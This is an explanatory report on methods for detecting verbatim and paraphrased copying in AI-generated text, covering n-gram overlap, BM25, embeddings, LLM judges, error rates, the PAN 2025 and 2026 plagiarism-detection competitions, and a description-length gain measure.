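# Detecting Paraphrased Copying in AI Output: Methods, Reliability and Use in Copyright, Benchmark Audits and Judgments of Originality

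## Copying, paraphrase and independent writing: the terms and the basic methods

Copy detection means working out whether one text reproduces another. Universities use it to find plagiarism, and search engines use a form of it to avoid indexing the same page repeatedly. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made copy detection harder. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, and a model can repeat parts of that writing word for word or restate a passage in new words within seconds. It can also produce a paragraph that resembles an existing one only because both describe the same event or solve the same problem.

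Courts need to tell copying, paraphrase and independent writing apart when they decide whether an AI system's output infringes a copyright. Researchers who measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, need to do the same. They worry about contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Editors and reviewers face a similar problem when they ask whether a machine-written paper or proof is new.

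Paraphrase makes copying difficult to detect. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two units of language, from phrases to whole documents, that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. For example, "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but share no words. A small change in wording can also reverse the meaning, as when "not" is deleted from "Do not postpone what you seek to do".

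### One passage and four later texts

Suppose that a newspaper in an invented town prints this:

> The Varn bridge closed on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two steel beams. Repairs will take six weeks and cost four million euros.

A website reprints the passage unchanged, which is verbatim copying. Another site swaps one word and adds one, which is near-verbatim copying:

The Varn bridge closed on Tuesday after inspectors discovered cracks in two steel beams. Repairs will take six weeks and cost about four million euros.

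A blogger pastes the newspaper's passage into a chatbot and asks for a rewrite. The result is paraphrased reproduction, meaning that a source's content, structure or expression carries over in different words:

> Drivers lost their route over the Varn this Tuesday, when a safety check revealed fractures in a pair of girders. Mending them should last a month and a half, at a price of €4m.

Meanwhile a radio reporter who has never seen the newspaper writes up a briefing by the city engineer:

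> The Varn bridge closed on Tuesday because of cracks in its steel beams, the city engineer told a briefing. Buses will use the ferry road for six weeks.

The radio report is independent writing. If a language model had written it from the engineer's briefing alone, it would be independent generation, meaning output that resembles a source without deriving from it. The radio report opens with the same six words as the newspaper's text, so it looks more like that text than the blogger's version does. But the blogger's version has the newspaper's facts in the same order (closure, inspection, repair time, price) and adds nothing, while the radio report leaves out the price and adds the buses and the ferry road.

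### Similarity and derivation

How similar two texts are is a separate question from whether one came from the other. Anyone can assess similarity from the two texts alone, once they have chosen a measure. Derivation depends on what the writer had read, or what a model had in its training data or prompt, so the texts are only part of the evidence. Publication dates, drafts, session logs and shared mistakes can matter more than the degree of similarity.

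Researchers in several fields have found that similarity and copying do not always occur together. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Representational Similarity* that independently written documents "about the same topic may be highly similar", while a deeply rewritten document may only weakly resemble its source. In software, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, had AI agents rewrite programs with access to the original code. Many of the rewrites had similarity scores against the original no higher than those between unrelated programs. The researchers conclude that a high score is evidence of copying, but a low score is evidence of neither copying nor independence.

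Derivation also takes forms other than one text copying another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), a study of duplicated news, distinguishes between textual similarity, information dependence (whether one report derives from another), source independence (whether reporters gathered their information separately) and the truth of the claim. Two newspapers that each summarise the same press release have not copied each other, but they do not count as two independent sources. The two Varn stories would be related in the same way if the newspaper's reporter had attended the same briefing as the radio reporter.

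Access, the opportunity to have seen a source, does not prove copying either. In the 2026 plagiarism task at PAN, a series of shared evaluations for text analysis, the organisers gave language models two to four scientific papers at a time and told them to merge the papers into a new one. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* that one of the 200 resulting documents dealt with digital health tools, although the two papers in the model's prompt concerned story-to-video production and a type of image-recognition model.

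Questions of copyright, contamination and originality depend on similarity and derivation to different degrees. A copyright claim needs both. The claimant must show that copying took place, and evidence of access to the work supports that inference. The claimant must also show that the output takes enough protected expression, a test lawyers call substantial similarity. Someone who arrives at the same words independently has not infringed, and copyright does not protect the facts about the bridge.

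Contamination depends on what was in the training data. If a training item poses the same problem as a test question in different words or code (a semantic duplicate), a model may have learned the answer before the test. This is true whether one item was copied from the other or the two were written independently, so only similarity in content matters at this stage. Derivation becomes relevant at the next step, when an auditor asks whether the model answered correctly because it was trained on that item.

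If originality means novelty, what matters is similarity to earlier work. An independently rediscovered proof is honest work, but the theorem is not new. *More of the same?* (2026) measures this kind of similarity as the percentage of a scientific paper's text that matches passages in the previous five years' literature. By this measure, which does not depend on what the writers had read, papers became less distinct from recent work between 2015 and 2025. If originality instead means that an author did not take ideas from others without credit, what matters is again whether the work was derived from theirs.

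### How the basic methods score a pair

N-gram overlap is the oldest of the methods in common use. A program lower-cases both texts, strips the punctuation, slides a window of *n* words along each one and collects the distinct runs, which search engineers call shingles. Stanford NLP's *Near-duplicates and shingling* gives the example "a rose is a rose is a rose", which yields three distinct four-word runs: "a rose is a", "rose is a rose" and "is a rose is". The usual score is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of runs the texts share divided by the number of distinct runs in both together:

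$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S(A)\cap S(B)|}{|S(A)\cup S(B)|}$$

The newspaper's passage has 24 words and so 22 three-word runs. The edited copy has 23 such runs, and 17 of them also occur in the original, so the score is 17 / (22 + 23 − 17) = 17/28, or 0.61. The scores for all four texts at three window lengths are as follows.

| Text compared with the newspaper | Single words | Three-word runs | Five-word runs |
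|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 24/24 = 1.00 | 22/22 = 1.00 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| Near-verbatim copy | 23/26 = 0.88 | 17/28 = 0.61 | 12/29 = 0.41 |
| Paraphrase | 5/48 = 0.10 | 0/54 = 0.00 | 0/50 = 0.00 |
| Independent report | 13/37 = 0.35 | 4/44 = 0.09 | 2/42 = 0.05 |

The radio reporter's independent report scores higher than the paraphrase in every column, so any threshold low enough to flag the paraphrase also flags the independent report. The sentences are invented, and another paraphrase might have kept a phrase or two, but these scoring methods can produce this ranking.

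The score also depends on the length of the text. Changing one word alters up to *n* runs, so two small edits lower the score of a 24-word passage to 0.41 on five-word runs, but would barely change the score of a full article. Thresholds therefore differ. Stanford's textbook suggests 0.9 for web pages, and Metales and colleagues used 0.6 on the opening 2,000 characters of news articles.

The Jaccard coefficient is also low when a short text is copied into a long one. If someone pastes the Varn passage into an article of 1,000 words, the two texts share 20 of 996 five-word runs, a score of 0.02. Lecture slides from Princeton define a second measure for such cases, containment, which is the number of shared runs divided by the number of runs in one of the texts. The containment of the passage in the article is 20/20, or 1.

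A related approach looks for long word-for-word matches. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured the share of a chatbot's output found in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. The edited Varn copy would meet this threshold, with a match of 65 characters, but the longest string the radio report shares with the newspaper is 33 characters.

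BM25 is a search formula. It treats one text as a query and ranks a collection of documents by the words they share with it, in any order, and it gives rare words more weight. Each query word *t* that occurs in a document *D* contributes a product of two factors:

$$\text{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\ln\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

The logarithm is the rarity weight, where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n_t* is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million articles, with "Varn" in 50 of them and "Tuesday" in 200,000, the weights are about 9.9 and 1.4, so a match on the bridge's name counts about seven times as much as a match on the weekday. The fraction on the right grows with *f_t*, the number of times the word occurs in the document, but it levels off, which limits how much repeating a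 word can raise a page's score. It also corrects for the document's length |*D*| relative to the average length *L*. The constants *k₁* and *b* are often set to about 1.2 and 0.75.

With the newspaper's passage as the query, BM25 would still retrieve the paraphrase, because both contain "Varn". It would rank the radio report higher, because that report also contains "bridge", "cracks", "steel" and "beams". BM25 scores have no fixed scale, so they can rank the candidates for one query, but a score of 31 can't be interpreted on its own.

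Embedding similarity is an attempt to get past the words. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand of them. Training has adjusted the network so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. A program then computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

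Identical texts score 1. Long documents need more steps. The baselines in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025) split both documents into paragraphs, matched each paragraph of the suspicious document to the closest one in the source, and kept the pairs that scored above a cut-off. The cut-off came from training examples with known answers, because no theory supplies one.

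An embedding model should score the Varn paraphrase far above its word overlap, because "girders" and "beams" mean nearly the same, as do "a month and a half" and "six weeks". The radio report should score high too, because it is about the same closure of the same bridge. Metales and colleagues found this pattern in real news. Across several models, independent reports of an event had median cosine similarities of 0.84 to 0.94 with the original article, compared with 0.89 to 0.98 for machine rewrites of it.

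An LLM judge is a language model that is given both texts and an instruction, such as to decide whether the second reproduces the first and quote the passages that show it. The model returns a label, sometimes with a grade and reasons. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for assessing the novelty of research papers, uses an LLM judge to find passages of 30 or more words with high overlap and label each as direct copying or paraphrase. Because the judge can invent quotations, a separate program checks every reported passage against both papers. Human readers make the final judgment, since a close match may have an innocent explanation, such as one paper being an extended version of the other.

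A judge can weigh features that the other methods miss. In the Varn case, it might detect that the paraphrase has the newspaper's selection of facts in the newspaper's order, which is some evidence of derivation. But it compares only the two texts and has no record of who read what. Guo and colleagues add that its decisions may depend on how the prompt is worded.

Researchers can check a judge against simpler measures. *From Small to Large* (2026), a contamination study of medical benchmarks, had a judge mark models' attempts to reconstruct test questions. Reconstructions that the judge accepted had a mean embedding similarity of 0.571 to the real question, against 0.431 for those it rejected. This difference gives the judge some support, but a judge that merely rewarded a shared topic would produce the same pattern.

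### Finding the candidates first

The methods described so far require both an AI output and its suspected source. Usually an investigator has only the output, such as an AI-written paper, and the source, if there is one, is somewhere among millions of documents. Comparing 10,000 outputs with 10 million documents means checking 100 billion pairs, which would take an LLM judge about 3,200 years at one second per pair. Source retrieval reduces this work by using a fast method to search the whole collection for a short list of candidates, which a slower method then checks.

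Stanford's textbook describes a shortcut for finding near-duplicates. A program converts every run of words into a number, applies one random reshuffling to all the possible numbers, and records the smallest resulting number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard coefficient. Repeating this with 200 reshufflings gives each document a sketch of 200 numbers, and the fraction of positions at which two sketches agree estimates the overlap. Only documents whose sketches have something in common need to be compared. This method would miss the Varn paraphrase, which shares no three-word run with its source, but BM25 or a search over embeddings could still find it.

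*Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) divides the work in the same way, into a source retrieval subtask and a text alignment subtask. In text alignment, a system matches plagiarised paragraphs to their source paragraphs. The matches become less clear as the rewriting gets heavier, because one paragraph may merge several sources, or one source paragraph may be spread over several new ones. In the 2026 competition the systems had to search 100,000 scientific articles, and Greiner-Petter and colleagues scored them partly by recall at a cut-off, the fraction of a document's true sources that appear among the first *N* results.

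The comparison step cannot recover a source that retrieval misses. If retrieval puts 80% of the true sources on the list and the comparison step identifies 90% of those, the whole system finds 72%.

### Error rates and rare copies

Recall is the share of real copies that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of items that are not copies but are flagged anyway. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real copies, so it is the figure that matters when deciding what to do about a flagged item. It depends both on the detector and on how common copies are in the material under test.

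A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common copies are among the pairs it checks. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, run on 1,000,000 pairs of texts of which 100 are copies, would find 90 of the copies. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900 pairs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Its precision would be 90 / (90 + 9,999), or about 0.9%. On a test set of 100 copies and 100 other pairs, the same detector would find 90 copies and raise one false alarm, for a precision of 99%. For half of its flags to be correct in the large collection, its false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

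Retrieval helps because it raises the proportion of copies among the pairs that the detector checks. Suppose the short lists hold 1,000 pairs, 90 of them copies. At the same rates, the detector finds 81 copies and raises about 9 false alarms, so precision rises to 90%. But the pairs on a short list that aren't copies were retrieved because they look like copies, so a false positive rate measured on random pairs will not hold for them. If the detector flags 20% of them, precision drops to 31%.

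A researcher estimates a test's false positive rate by running it on a negative control, a set of texts known to be independent of the original. The control texts have to be on the same subject as the original. Moumoula and colleagues give the example of face-swapping programs, which use certain standard code libraries whoever writes them. A researcher who used only unrelated programs as the control would mistake those shared libraries for evidence of copying.

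Such controls take effort to build. Metales and colleagues first used a program to select pairs of news articles that seemed to report the same event independently. When they checked 40 of these pairs by hand, only 11 were independent reports of the same event; 21 concerned different events and 7 drew on a common source. They then assembled 250 new pairs, and two of the researchers labelled every pair without seeing the detector's scores. The two agreed on 225 pairs, including 100 that were independent reports. The test wrongly flagged one of those 100, an estimated false-alarm rate of 1%, but with so few pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 5%. At 5%, the million-pair example would produce nearly 50,000 false alarms instead of 9,999.

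A control can also be contaminated. To measure how much text overlaps with the web by chance, Aerni and colleagues collected human writing on the same tasks they had given chatbots, using only texts posted after the models' training data ended. The median human text had no 50-character match, but the average overlap for film reviews was over 7%, which they traced to plagiarism by some reviewers.

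### Copied source or machine author

Tools that estimate whether a machine wrote a text look for statistical patterns typical of machine prose, such as how predictable each word is. They need no candidate source, and they don't show whether the text resembles or derives from one. A chatbot's write-up of the engineer's briefing would be machine-written but not copied from the newspaper, while the blogger's paraphrase would be a copy even if written by hand. Guo and colleagues likewise separate AI involvement from reuse of a source, since either can occur without the other.

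Universities and publishers have a practical reason to separate plagiarism detection from the detection of AI-generated text, because many researchers now use AI legitimately to polish or expand their own prose. Greiner-Petter and colleagues therefore argue that plagiarism detection cannot rely on AI classifiers and must keep looking for uncredited reuse of ideas and text. PAN runs AI-generated text detection as a separate task.

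## Finding the sources of machine-written papers: word matching against embeddings

PAN's 2025 and 2026 plagiarism competitions are useful for comparing word matching with embeddings because the organisers generated the plagiarised papers with language models and so knew every source. In 2025 competitors received two papers and had to find the paragraphs that one had taken from the other. Embeddings did far better than word matching at this. In 2026 competitors received only the plagiarised paper and had to find its sources in a large collection. A plain word-matching search (BM25) beat embeddings at this task, and the winning system combined the two.

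### 2025: paraphrased paragraphs inside real papers

The organisers began with 100,000 papers from arXiv, an online archive used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. An embedding model paired each paper with the one most similar to it. One paper in each pair became the source and the other the host. The organisers picked some of the host's paragraphs at random, added any that cited the source, and matched each to the closest paragraph in the source. The closeness score gave 50% of its weight to embedding similarity, 40% to shared words and 10% to similarity of section titles. A language model then paraphrased the source paragraph, and the paraphrase replaced the host's paragraph without a citation. Between 20% and 100% of the host's paragraphs were replaced, depending on the pair.

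Three models of different sizes paraphrased the text, using prompts of varying difficulty. For 60% of the paragraphs, the instruction was to paraphrase for a professional audience. For another 30%, it was to use new sentence structures and as few shared tokens as possible. For the remaining 10%, the models also received the preceding paragraph, so that the new text would follow on from it.

A quarter of the planned pairs contained no plagiarism. Some consisted of two untouched papers. In the rest, which the organisers called "altered", a model had paraphrased some of the host paper's own paragraphs without using the source. The altered pairs serve as a negative control, showing whether a system flags machine prose instead of copying.

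The organisers report that simple embedding methods reached up to 0.8 recall and 0.5 precision. Those figures come from one baseline, the embedding model Linq-Embed-Mistral, which the organisers added after the competition and which outscored all four competing teams. Two other embedding baselines had recall of 0.54 and 0.40, with precision below 0.2. The best team had recall of 0.46 and precision of 0.45. A word-matching program from PAN's 2012 competition, which looks for runs of words that both documents share, found only 5% of the plagiarism.

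*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* also reports the systems' results on an older PAN test set, dated 2015 in the abstract and 2012 in the results table. The averages below count every case equally, whatever its length.

| System | What it compares | Recall, 2025 data | Precision, 2025 data | Recall, older data | Precision, older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq baseline | Paragraph embeddings | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
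| Qwen2 baseline | Paragraph embeddings | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Foshan University | Sentence embeddings | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui | Several sentence similarity scores | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Jrluo | Shared words, then a trained classifier | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 2012 baseline | Shared word runs | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.93 |

Most of the embedding systems scored far worse on the older data, while the 2012 program improved. One reason is that earlier competitions had inserted plagiarism one sentence at a time, and sometimes in smaller pieces, while the embedding baselines compared whole paragraphs. Linq therefore reported each copied passage in the older data about eight times. PAN's main score, called plagdet, penalises this by dividing F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, by the logarithm of one plus the number of detections per passage.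 Weighted by passage length, Linq's plagdet fell from 0.61 to 0.17, although its F1 fell only from about 0.68 to 0.55.

The Foshan system reported each passage about once and still found almost nothing, so fragmentation does not explain its poor result. Like the baselines, it used a similarity cut-off set on the 2025 training data. A cut-off that suits heavily paraphrased scientific paragraphs may be wrong for other texts. The organisers conclude that none of the methods is robust to a change of data, but they did not test the possible causes separately.

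The baseline built on the Llama language model also flagged altered paragraphs at about twice the rate of plagiarised ones, so its flags were more likely to be wrong than right. The organisers suspect their pairing method caused this, because every host already resembled its source before anyone inserted a paragraph, and a weak embedding model could not distinguish this general resemblance from copying.

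Word matching looks better on the 2025 data when the task is only to decide whether a pair of papers contains any plagiarism. Guo and colleagues tested this on 6,791 of the pairs as a comparison for their own method, source-conditioned description-length gain, which measures how much a candidate source helps a model predict a text. Overlap of short runs of words had a recall of 0.96 and wrongly flagged 39% of the pairs without plagiarism. Linq's embeddings had nearly the same recall but wrongly flagged 66%. For runs of four words, the best cut-off was an overlap of only about 4% of the suspicious paper's words. Paraphrasing probably leaves a few stock phrases in each paragraph, too few to locate the paragraph but enough to add up over a whole paper. A false positive rate of 39% is still much too high to support an accusation.

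### 2026: several papers merged into one

The 2025 papers weren't realistic, since a plagiarist doesn't usually swap paragraphs into someone else's published article. *Overview of PAN 2026* adds that simple embedding comparisons found the swapped paragraphs too easily. For 2026, Greiner-Petter and colleagues assumed a plagiarist who wants a plausible paper with as little work as possible and without being caught, so they had language models write whole papers out of several real ones.

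They chose 1,000 seed papers from across arXiv's subject categories and found three related papers for each. Each related paper had to be similar to its seed but not a near-duplicate, and the selection penalised shared wording in titles and abstracts.

Each plagiarised paper used two, three or four of these sources, and the models merged them in a chain. With sources A, B and C, a model first merged A and B into a new paper and then merged that paper with C. Every merge had three steps:

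1. The model combined the two abstracts into one.
2. It cut the combined abstract to about a third of its length and made it read as a single study.
3. It wrote a full paper from the short abstract and the two texts, under instructions to paraphrase, to copy no large chunks and to invent no experiments or numerical results.

Starting from the abstracts was meant to stop the models from writing something like a literature survey, which would have made the joins between texts obvious. Merging two texts at a time kept the prompts short.

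The organisers divided the 1,000 sets of sources equally among four models: gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 27B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama. The models produced 898 usable papers. Most failures occurred because mathematical notation broke the output format.

A length threshold then removed about 30% of each model's papers. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the rest out of ten, with points for distinctive clues to the sources, visible traces of more than one source, and moderate difficulty. GPT-5.4 used those scores to choose 50 papers per model. Of the final 200 papers, 32 had two sources, 122 had three and 46 had four. The results below therefore come from papers that other language models had judged traceable.

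Competitors had to find the sources of each paper in a corpus that the organisers said contained 100,000 articles. Guo and colleagues later ran their own experiments on the data and counted 86,822 articles.

### How nDCG@10 scores a search

The main measure was nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain at a cut-off of ten. It looks at the first ten results and gives credit for each true source, with more credit for important sources and for high positions. The sum for one search is

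$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where *rel_i* is the relevance grade of the document in position *i*, and zero if that document is not a source. Dividing by the sum for a perfect ranking gives a number between 0 and 1.

The organisers gave lower grades to sources that entered the chain earlier, because those sources had passed through more rounds of rewriting. If a paper merges A and B and then adds C, the grades are 1, 1 and 2. A and B are therefore worth 2¹ − 1 = 1 point each, and C is worth 2² − 1 = 3. The perfect ranking puts C first and scores 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.131. Three imperfect rankings would score as follows.

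| Position of C | Position of A | Position of B | DCG@10 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 3.746 | 0.91 |
| 1 | not in the top ten | not in the top ten | 3.000 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.792 | 0.68 |

A search that finds only C and ranks it first scores higher than one that finds all three sources but ranks C fifth. A respectable average score can therefore hide many missed sources, as it did in the competition. Nearly every team had a cluster of papers for which it found the last source in the chain but neither of the first two.

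### Results

The organisers received 26 submissions from six teams and ran three baselines. Recall@10 and recall@100 are the shares of true sources found in the top 10 and top 100 results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the position of the first true source, so it is 1 if a true source always comes first.

| System | Method | nDCG@10 | Recall@10 | Recall@100 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
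| JLP (winner) | BM25 and embeddings, sentence by sentence | 0.799 | 0.854 | 0.963 | 0.976 |
| ENGsTF | BM25, embeddings and a reranking model | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.840 | 0.908 |
| FosuAI | BM25, paragraph by paragraph | 0.626 | 0.630 | none reported | 0.935 |
| Baseline | BM25 | 0.553 | 0.577 | 0.782 | 0.832 |
| Baseline | Linq embeddings | 0.391 | 0.445 | 0.726 | 0.699 |
| ENGsTF | Embeddings only | 0.385 | 0.433 | 0.676 | 0.647 |
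| Baseline | Number matching | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.220 | 0.321 |

BM25 beat Linq, the embedding model that had ranked first in 2025, by 0.553 to 0.391. Adding BM25 to one of the ENGsTF team's embedding models raised its score from 0.385 to 0.585. FosuAI used no embeddings but finished ahead of three of the six runs in which JLP and ENGsTF combined BM25 with embeddings.

The number-matching baseline was based on the observation, from the generated papers, that language models rarely change numbers when they paraphrase. A plagiarised paper should therefore share unusually many numbers with its sources. The baseline did poorly as a search method, probably because a paper merged from several sources drops most of the numbers in each one, while many unrelated papers share common numbers.

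### What the winner did

A system that combines BM25 with embeddings has to merge two lists of results, and it can't simply add the scores, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1 and a BM25 score has no fixed scale. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using positions only. *NoveltyScope* (2026), a system that helps researchers judge whether a paper is new, uses a standard form of it:

$$s(d)=\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_{\text{BM25}}(d)}+\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_{\text{emb}}(d)}$$

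A document in 20th place on both lists gets 1/80 + 1/80 = 0.025, while one in first place on one list and absent from the other gets 1/61, or 0.016. Agreement between the two methods can therefore count for more than a single high position.

The winning team, JLP, split each suspicious paper into sentences and used each sentence as a query. One search ran BM25 over the full text of the source papers, and another compared the sentence's embedding with embeddings of the source papers' paragraphs. The system merged the results for each sentence with reciprocal rank fusion, then added up each source paper's scores across all the sentences.

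JLP made 200 practice queries from the source corpus and used them to tune its settings, including query length. Single-sentence queries worked better than all the longer ones, which ran up to ten sentences, and better than using the full document. The organisers think this is because a narrow query isolates the evidence for one source.

Suppose a merged paper has sixty sentences derived from C and ten from A. A query made from the whole paper consists mostly of C's vocabulary, so papers that resemble C will crowd A out of the top ten. If each sentence is its own query, A has ten chances to come first. JLP's scores fit this account. Every strong team except JLP had a cluster of papers for which its system found only the last source.

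Tuning also explains some of the result, and may inflate it. JLP was tuned on synthetic queries and then tested on synthetic papers. Someone checking real manuscripts would have no tuning data that matched them so closely.

### Why word matching did so well

Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute BM25's strength to the vocabulary of the papers. About two thirds of the 200 drew on physics papers and about a third on computer science. Both fields use many technical terms that have no good synonyms. A model can rewrite "we measured the gap in a kagome magnet" as "our experiments determine the gap of a kagome magnet", but it is unlikely to rename the kagome lattice.

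BM25 gives rare words more weight, so a source scores higher when its rare words survive the paraphrase. A full-length paper contains many rare words, and its source is likely to share more of them than other papers on the same subject do. In the 24-word passage about the Varn bridge, only one rare word survived.

A single embedding for a whole paper works less well here because it mostly records the paper's topic, and a collection of this size contains many papers on the same topic.

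But the comparison depends on how much text goes into each embedding. Guo and colleagues reran the 2026 search with several methods. BM25 scored about 0.50 whether the query was the full paper or a sentence. The embedding model BGE-M3 scored 0.448 when it embedded the full paper and 0.624 when each sentence was a separate query. Linq, the model behind the organisers' 0.391, reached 0.743 when the researchers compared single sentences with chunks of the source papers.

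The 2026 competition supports the claim that BM25 beats embeddings on technical papers when both work with long stretches of text, and that it needs much less computation. Embeddings of single sentences can beat BM25, and they also beat some combinations of methods. For example, an equal-weight fusion of BM25 with two Linq searches scored 0.686, below Linq's sentence search alone.

Systems also generally had higher nDCG@10 on papers by gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.5 than on those by the two 8-billion-parameter models, but MRR showed no such pattern. Greiner-Petter and colleagues infer that the small models lose more of the early sources along the chain, while the last source remains easy to find.

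### The unfiltered papers

Because a real plagiarist would not check that a paper still contained traceable material, the organisers built another dataset with fewer controls. They gave gpt-oss-120b three source papers in a single prompt and told it to write one new, original paper, with a target length for each section. They did not then use a language model to select the traceable results. After they removed faulty outputs, 543 papers remained.

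Greiner-Petter and colleagues corrected their results for this dataset after publication, when Ziqian Zhang reported a problem that turned out to be invalid queries. In the corrected version, BM25 scored 0.477 and Linq 0.450, so word matching had lost nearly all its advantage. Among the first 100 results, embeddings found more sources than BM25 (0.789 against 0.734). The filter on the main dataset had favoured papers with distinctive clues, and the organisers acknowledge that their generation and filtering helped BM25. This may explain some of the 2026 gap between word matching and embeddings, although the two datasets also differ in their models and merging methods.

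Only four teams had submitted code that the organisers could run on the new papers, and JLP was not among them. The nDCG of FosuAI's paragraph-by-paragraph BM25 rose from 0.626 to 0.699, but its MRR fell from 0.935 to 0.774, as did the MRR of nearly every other system. The two sets of nDCG scores are not quite comparable, because all three sources had the same grade for the new papers. Ranking one source first and missing the other two would earn 0.47, against 0.73 for finding C alone in the earlier example.

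More of the unfiltered papers were too difficult for any system. The organisers think the model was freer to invent material and ignore some of its sources. The answer key lists every paper in the prompt, so a system can lose points for missing a source the model never used. The organisers therefore consider MRR the more useful measure on this dataset, since it requires only one source to be findable. They had no clear answer on whether some of the papers contain enough source material to count as plagiarism, and they kept the dataset out of the main ranking.

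### No honest papers among the queries

The original plan for 2026 included authentic papers, for which a system would have had to report that the corpus held no source. It also included papers from medicine, the humanities and the social sciences, where technical terms might help BM25 less. The final 200 papers include no authentic ones, and their sources all come from arXiv. PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026* (2026), the instructions for competitors, states that a language model wrote every suspicious paper from at least two sources and asks for up to 1,000 ranked candidates per paper, so no system had to decide whether copying had occurred.

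The competition therefore measured source retrieval, and nobody can calculate a false positive rate from its results. A paper with no copying would also produce a ranked list, probably headed by earlier work on the same subject. Rank fusion can make that list look convincing, because a document that tops both searches for a sentence gets the same score whether it is the sentence's source or only the closest match in the collection. Ranking first for many sentences might distinguish a real source, but testing that would require a set of papers with no copying and a cut-off, and the 2026 competition had neither.

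## Testing whether a text depends on a source

The PAN systems ranked papers by resemblance, so a high rank was only indirect evidence that a paper had supplied any material. Evidence of dependence requires comparing the text with what would have been written without the source. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they approximate it. Some remove the source from a language model's prompt, and others control whether it enters the training data.

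### How much a source helps a model predict a text

Guo and colleagues published source-conditioned description-length gain (SCDG) in August 2026. It uses a language model as a measuring instrument. Such a model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program runs the suspicious text *P* through the model twice, once alone and once with a candidate source *S* placed in front of it. Each time it records the probability that the model gave to the tokens *P* actually contains. If *P* reuses material from *S*, those tokens should be easier to predict when *S* is present. The gain is

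$$D(P\leftarrow S)=\ln\frac{p(P\mid S)}{p(P)}$$

The name comes from data compression. A program can store a predictable text in fewer bits than a surprising one, and the ideal length is the negative logarithm of the text's probability. *D* is therefore how much shorter the stored version of *P* can be for someone who already has *S*.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits exactly into one term per token:

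$$D(P\leftarrow S)=\sum_i g_i,\qquad g_i=\ln\frac{p(w_i\mid S,\,w_{<i})}{p(w_i\mid w_{<i})}$$

Here *wᵢ* is the token at position *i* and *w* with the subscript "<*i*" stands for all the tokens before it.

The blogger's version of the Varn bridge story says "Mending them should last a month and a half". A model might give "month" a probability of 0.01 without the newspaper's text, because a repair could last a day, a week or a year, and 0.20 with the newspaper's "six weeks" in front of it. The gain is ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the probability of the next word, "and", rises from 0.30 to 0.60, it adds 0.7. A word that the newspaper's text makes less likely, falling from 0.002 to 0.001, subtracts 0.7. The total gain for the three words is 3.0 nats, an average of 1.0 per token.

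Guo and colleagues score a document by averaging the gain over all its tokens or over only those with the largest gains, such as the top 2%. The top-gain version suits a text that takes only some of its material from *S*, because a few copied paragraphs among pages of unrelated prose would barely raise the full average. They used three existing models of about 8 billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3) without further training.

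The first experiment tested whether the gain responds to the source itself. It used 300 pairs from the PAN 2025 data in which a known passage of the source had been paraphrased into another paper. Each source passage was cut into eight chunks, of which none, two, four, six or all were kept, and the gaps were filled with news text of the same length. With all the chunks kept, the average gain over the plagiarised passages was 0.16 to 0.17 nats per token higher than with none, depending on the model. Over the rest of the same papers, it was less than 0.02 higher. The gain therefore tracks how much of the relevant passage is present. But the filler was unrelated news, so the experiment doesn't show whether another physics paper on the same subject would also have raised the gain.

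### Results on plagiarised papers

The paired benchmark comes closer to answering that question, because the PAN 2025 organisers paired each paper with a similar one before inserting anything. Guo and colleagues chose a cut-off on 5,432 pairs, tested it on 1,359 others, and repeated this with 20 random splits of the data. The best average-gain version, which used Llama, had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.97.

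The precision looks good partly because 70% of the test pairs contained plagiarism. The same version wrongly flagged about 82 of the 404 pairs without plagiarism (20%). At that rate, if only 1% of pairs were plagiarised, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. On the same test data, word-run overlap wrongly flagged about twice as many pairs, and the Linq embeddings more than three times as many.

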